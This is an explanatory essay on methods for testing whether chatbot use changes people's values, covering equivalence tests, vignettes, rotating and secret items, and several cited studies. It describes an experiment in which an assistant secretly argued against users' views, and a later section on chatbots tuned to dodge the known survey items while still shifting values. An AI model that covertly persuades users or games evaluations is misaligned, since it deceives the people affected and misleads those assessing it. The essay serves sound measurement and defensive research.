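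Even questions on the right subject can miss a change. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for five minutes. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI did not find it significantly more empathic or enjoyable than those who got a human found their partner, but they were more likely to choose an AI for next time. Someone who asked only about empathy and enjoyment would have missed this difference.

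The scale must also allow answers to rise. The participants who cared most at the start, and ticked 6 on a six-point scale in March, cannot give a higher answer in April even if they have come to care more. If 40% of participants start at 6 and stay there, and everyone else's answer rises by 0.4, the average rises by only 0.24.

The best way to check whether unchanged answers reflect unchanged values is to include a treatment that should change the answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) included a single openly persuasive conversation that serves as this check. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, all of which used an AI assistant for eight weeks. In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to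 everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had the openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved answers to three questions by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved the same three questions by 0.36. The small first result therefore can't be due to questions that are unable to register a change. (The open conversation could still have moved some answers without moving the underlying attitude, so it tests the questions' sensitivity and not their meaning.)

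### Excluding a shift that matters

Researchers often write "no effect" when they mean the effect was not statistically significant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the phrase in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. A small study can easily produce a non-significant result even when values have changed a lot.

Equivalence testing turns the usual procedure around. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest shift they would care about. They then test whether they can reject a shift as large as the margin in either direction:

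- (difference + margin) ÷ standard error must be above 1.645
- (difference − margin) ÷ standard error must be below −1.645

These limits apply to large samples at the usual 5% level. A result meets both exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose researchers set an equivalence margin of 0.2 points on an achievement score with a standard deviation of 1, and chatbot users score 0.05 points above the control group. With 430 people per group, the standard error is √(2/430) = 0.068, and the two one-sided test statistics are 3.7 and −2.2. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.16, so the researchers can reject a shift of 0.2 or more in either direction. With 50 people per group, the same difference has an interval from −0.28 to 0.38. The difference is not significantly different from zero in either study, but only the larger study gives evidence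 of stability.

The number of people needed in each group is about

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ margin²

for an 80% chance of success, with the margin in standard deviations. Lakens gives these figures:

| Margin | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 88 |
| 0.3 | 191 | 242 |
| 0.2 | 429 | 542 |
| 0.1 | 1,713 | 2,165 |

The sample size calculations assume that the true effect is exactly zero. If it is 0.1 and the margin is 0.2, the researchers need about 1,240 people per group, because the true effect is only half as far from the margin as zero is.

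Surveying the same people twice reduces the number of people needed. If scores correlate at .83 between the two surveys, as Schwartz's achievement scores did, individual changes have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − .83)) = 0.58. A margin of 0.2 is then 0.34 standard deviations of change, and 146 people per group are enough. More people are needed if the chatbot affects people differently, because their changes then vary more.

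Teng and colleagues planned their study of moral judgements to detect large effects, of half a standard deviation. With the 47 people who returned after two weeks, an equivalence test would have had 80% power to rule out only changes larger than about 0.43 standard deviations of the change scores. So the ratings that did not change significantly are weak evidence that the judgements stayed the same.

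Choosing the margin is harder than the arithmetic. Medical researchers can sometimes base it on the smallest improvement that patients notice. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with lower back pain begin to say they feel "slightly better" when their pain rating improves by 9 mm on a 100 mm line. This approach doesn't suit influence that people don't notice. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used a margin of 0.1 standard deviations after finding no substantive reason to choose any particular number. When there is no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, this gives a margin of about 0.4, which is nearly twice the effect of the opinionated writing assistants in 2023. A finding of stability would then depend on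 the study's resources rather than on how large a change matters.

A better basis for the margin is how the shift would affect people's decisions. If values follow a bell curve and half of a population care enough about achievement to take a job that keeps them away from their families, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations would increase that share to 58%. A rise of 0.1 would increase it to 54%. Someone who thinks that four more people in a hundred is too many should choose a margin below 0.1 and recruit enough participants to test it. Researchers should also commit to the margin before they see the data, because almost any result counts as "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough.

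The basic income experiment had 2,566 final respondents, enough to narrow the 90% interval to between about 0.004 and 0.064, which excludes a shift of 0.1. The interval also excludes zero, so the hidden persuasion had a small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the persuasion would change about 1 vote in 100, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

That average includes the 40% of treated participants whose assistant never mentioned basic income. For people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side because of the experiment, the estimated effect is 0.068, with a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.13, so a shift of 0.1 is still possible. Researchers studying an AI's effect on heavy users need a precise estimate for those users, not only for everyone who was offered the AI.

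### People who move in opposite directions

In the basic income experiment, the AI argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, each towards the other side. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, average support would have fallen by only 0.10, although the typical person had moved three times as far. Velez and colleagues kept these shifts from cancelling out by measuring each person's change in the direction the AI had argued. This method can't be used for an ordinary chatbot, which has no assigned direction.

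An agreeable chatbot may make people on both sides of an issue more extreme, which can leave the average answer unchanged. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models.

Researchers can detect such movements from the spread of the scores and from **rank-order stability**, which is how well people keep their relative positions. They usually measure this stability as the correlation between scores on the two surveys. The table assumes that scores for a value start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it leaves out measurement error.

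| What happened | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moved | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A random half rose by 0.6 and the rest fell by 0.6 | 0 | 1.17 | .86 |
| People above average rose by 0.6 and people below fell by 0.6 | 0 | 1.52 | .97 |
| People above average fell by 0.6 and people below rose by 0.6 | 0 | 0.63 | .82 |
| People traded places, typically moving by 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | .82 |

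In the third row, everyone keeps the same rank, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would find high stability in a population that had split into two camps. In the last row, the mean and the spread both look unchanged, and only the correlation is lower.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests of whether two whole distributions, not just their means, are close enough to count as the same. Such tests would detect the changes in spread. But a test that compares the March and April distributions will miss the change in the last row, because the distribution stays the same when people trade places.

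Real answers contain error, so the correlation will be below 1 even if nobody changes, and the control group shows by how much. If the control group's correlation is .83, the movement in the second row would lower the treated group's correlation to about .73, and a study would need roughly 230 people per group to detect that difference reliably. Careless clicking and AI-written answers can also lower the correlation, and a change in how people use the answer scale can alter the spread. These measures therefore show where values may have changed, but researchers still have to check the items as before.

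A third kind of stability concerns the order of values within one person. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) compared all three kinds in language models rather than people, using the Portrait Values Questionnaire. To measure this in Ines, a researcher would correlate her ten value scores in March with her ten in April. If achievement and benevolence had swapped places, the correlation would fall, even if another user's opposite swap had kept the group averages the same. Each person gets a separate correlation, so researchers can look up what the least stable people discussed with the chatbot.

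### A panel that gave two answers about loneliness

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for a year. Loneliness isn't a value, but the study shows how a finding of "no change" can depend on which questions researchers ask.

The participants answered four surveys, four months apart. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), between 26% and 30% of them at any one time reported using chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. They also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people over the past four months, and completed a broader measure of social connection.

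On the single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months later, but on the broader measure, increased use did not significantly predict less connection. On both measures, lonelier people later turned to chatbots more. Two teams that each used only one of these measures could have reached opposite conclusions about whether chatbots make people lonelier.

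Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is the more stable of the two. She says of the effect of chatbots, "We wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image." This is plausible, but a measure can also be stable because its questions are so general that people answer them from a settled view of themselves and overlook a bad few months.

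The single question also has weaknesses. Someone who has got used to a chatbot that answers at three in the morning may start to feel neglected by friends who are as attentive as ever. Her answer would rise because she expected more of human company. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real loss of closeness with only one question.

The two results may also differ less than they seem. Suppose the effect on the single question were 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, and the effect on the broader measure were 0.02 with a standard error of 0.015. Only the first is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.025 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Researchers would have to test that difference before claiming that chatbots affect one and not the other, and they would need an equivalence test to claim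 that the broader measure stayed stable.

The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment have the same problem. They used only one of the three questions and showed no significant effect in any week, while all three questions together showed one at the end. But the weekly estimates were between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, each with a standard error of about 0.02, so some were quite close to the final estimate of 0.034, and both measures indicate that the effect was small.

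Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The study also had no random assignment, and Hedrih reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If the people chatbots affected most were also the most likely to drop out, those who remained would look more stable than users in general.

### Building a better battery

A trial that might end in a claim of stability should collect evidence for it from the start. For one value, the schedule could look like this:

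| | March | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six core items | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Three sets of rotating items | One set per person | A second set | The third set |
| Held-back items | Nobody | A random half | The other half |
| Vignettes | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| A choice with real money | Nobody | Everyone | Everyone |

**An unexposed comparison group** shows what would have happened without the AI. If a recession lowers everyone's ambition by 0.2 while a chatbot raises its users' ambition by 0.2, the users' answers will stay flat, and only the fall in the comparison group will reveal the chatbot's effect. The right comparison group depends on the question. In the basic income experiment, the comparison groups also used an AI assistant, so comparing them with the exposed group isolates the effect of the hidden instructions but can't show how eight weeks of using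 an assistant affects people.

Influence can also spread between people. If Ines tells a colleague in the control group about the founders, his ambitions may change too, and the gap between the groups would then understate the effect. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a medical chatbot, assigned 117 physicians to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed one, and gave a random half of the exposed physicians' patients access to the chatbot. Comparing the patients without access in the two groups shows whether the chatbot changed how physicians treated patients who never used it. A trial of values could similarly include some workplaces where nobody gets the chatbot.

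**Rotating items** reduce the chance that people repeat remembered answers, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. The core items stay the same so that researchers can still look for response shifts. **Held-back items** remove that chance because participants see each one only once and have no earlier answer to repeat. Researchers don't need a March score for these items because random assignment made the groups alike at the start. If answers to the core items don't change but answers to the held-back items differ between the groups, the stability is limited to the familiar questions.

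**Anchoring vignettes** address the change of standard that hid the rise in the six-item example. Participants read about fictional people and rate them on the same scale they use for themselves. For example, they rate how important success is to Lena, who has twice turned down a promotion to keep her afternoons free, and to Marta, who studies four evenings a week for a management exam. The descriptions stay the same, so any change in the ratings comes from a change in the participants.

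Suppose Lena has θ = 0 and Marta has θ = 1, and an item has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.8.

| | Lena | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| March | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| April, if the intercept fell by 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| April, if the loading rose to 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

If the ratings of Lena and Marta both fall by 0.4 while participants' ratings of themselves stay the same, adding back the 0.4 reveals a hidden rise of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Vignettes can also show what happened when two items moved and four did not. If people recalibrated on the four items that did not move, their ratings of Lena and Marta will fall on those four and stay the same on the other two. If values did not change and the two items that moved were biased, the vignette ratings may rise on those two.

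This requires people to judge Marta by the standard they apply to themselves, and to read her story as they did in March. A chatbot could change how they read the story. If the chatbot has often talked about burnout, users may now see Marta's four evenings of study as a sign of anxiety and lower her rating, even though their standard for ambition hasn't changed. Asking a few participants to explain their ratings would help catch this.

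Measuring **behaviour** avoids the answer scale, so a stricter standard for the word "ambitious" cannot hide a change in it. Researchers don't always need to set up a task. *Directional AI Advice* used the share of visits that ended in a prescription or a diagnostic test. But behaviour can stay the same even when values change. Ines could care much more about success and still not open a practice because she can't get a loan.

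**Delayed measurement** matters for null results as well as for lasting effects, because an early survey may come before the influence has happened. After five weeks of the basic income experiment, only a third of the treated participants had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and conversation starters to the platform in all groups, and by the end the share had reached 60%. A survey may also come too late. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the last survey, compared with 0.059 for openings within a week. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons causally, but the pattern would fit an influence that fades between conversations. If it does fade, a single survey could find little change even if users were making decisions while the effect was strongest.

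### A battery that the AI knows

Unchanged answers are weaker evidence of unchanged values if someone has optimized the AI to produce them. A company might survey users with the PVQ-RR before and after a month of use, and adjust its chatbot until the scores stop changing. The scores could stop changing because the chatbot influences people less, because it avoids the words in the 57 items while influencing values that the items don't cover, or because it reminds users of how they described themselves in the past, so that they repeat those descriptions.

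An AI can look less influential than it is when people are already familiar with the survey questions. In education research, familiarity can have the opposite effect and make a programme look more effective than it is. Halpin and Gilbert mention that pupils in a programme may already have met some of the content of researchers' own tests, which is one suspected reason for the larger effects on those tests.

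A developer can select a misleading result without intending to cheat. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which shifts how much people value achievement by 0.15 standard deviations, and each test has a standard error of 0.1. The developer releases the version with the smallest measured shift, which will typically be less than 0.02. That version influences people as much as the other 19 and was chosen only because of random error in its test. Testing it again on new participants would reveal the mistake.

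Testing a chatbot that has adapted to the survey questions requires new questions as well as new participants. An outside body could write twelve questions for each value, pick six at random for developers to use, and keep the other six secret. If users' answers stay the same on the six known questions but rise by 0.3 on the secret ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to wording, because the questions were split at random. The secret questions would have to stay out of training data and participants' chats, so each set would probably last for only a few studies.

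### Whether anyone can prove stability

A sceptic could object that these demands never end, because every anchor needs a justification, every vignette rests on assumptions, and there is always another value to measure.

The statistical part of the objection is correct, but it doesn't stop researchers from showing that an effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, states that researchers can never show that an effect is exactly zero, but they can test whether it is smaller than a chosen margin. In its example, two groups differ in mood by 0.32 points, and differences below 0.5 are considered too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200, the difference is significantly different from zero and also significantly smaller than 0.5, so the researchers can say that mood differed by too little to matter.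 Drug regulators have long accepted this kind of evidence that a cheaper medicine works as well as an existing one.

A change in the standard people judge themselves by might always be hiding a change in their values. Their answers stay the same only if the two changes cancel out, which can happen naturally in a common situation, when people compare themselves with peers who are changing in the same way. Suppose everyone in Ines's profession uses similar chatbots and becomes more ambitious together. If each of them judges her own ambition against the others', none will see any reason to change her answer. This becomes more likely as an AI's influence spreads, which also leaves fewer unexposed people for comparison.

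Researchers can still calculate how large a change in values a changed standard could mask. In the earlier example, the difference in answers lay between −0.06 and 0.16 boxes. If vignettes show that the intercepts moved by no more than 0.1 in either direction, the part of the difference due to θ lies between −0.16 and 0.26. Dividing by a loading of 0.8 gives a change in θ between −0.20 and 0.33. If the intercepts could have moved by 0.4, the range for θ widens to between −0.58 and 0.70. A reader who distrusts the vignettes can repeat the calculation with a larger limit on the intercept shift and see whether the conclusion still holds.

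Anyone who objects that a response shift might always explain stable answers should say the same of answers that moved, and would then have to give up on measuring influence altogether. Stability is still harder to show than change. One value that has clearly moved is enough to show that an AI changes values, but to show that it doesn't, researchers would have to test every value at risk, in every kind of user, for as long as people keep using it. No study will do that, but a good one could show that a month with a particular chatbot changed how much its users care about achievement by less than a third of a standard deviation on average.
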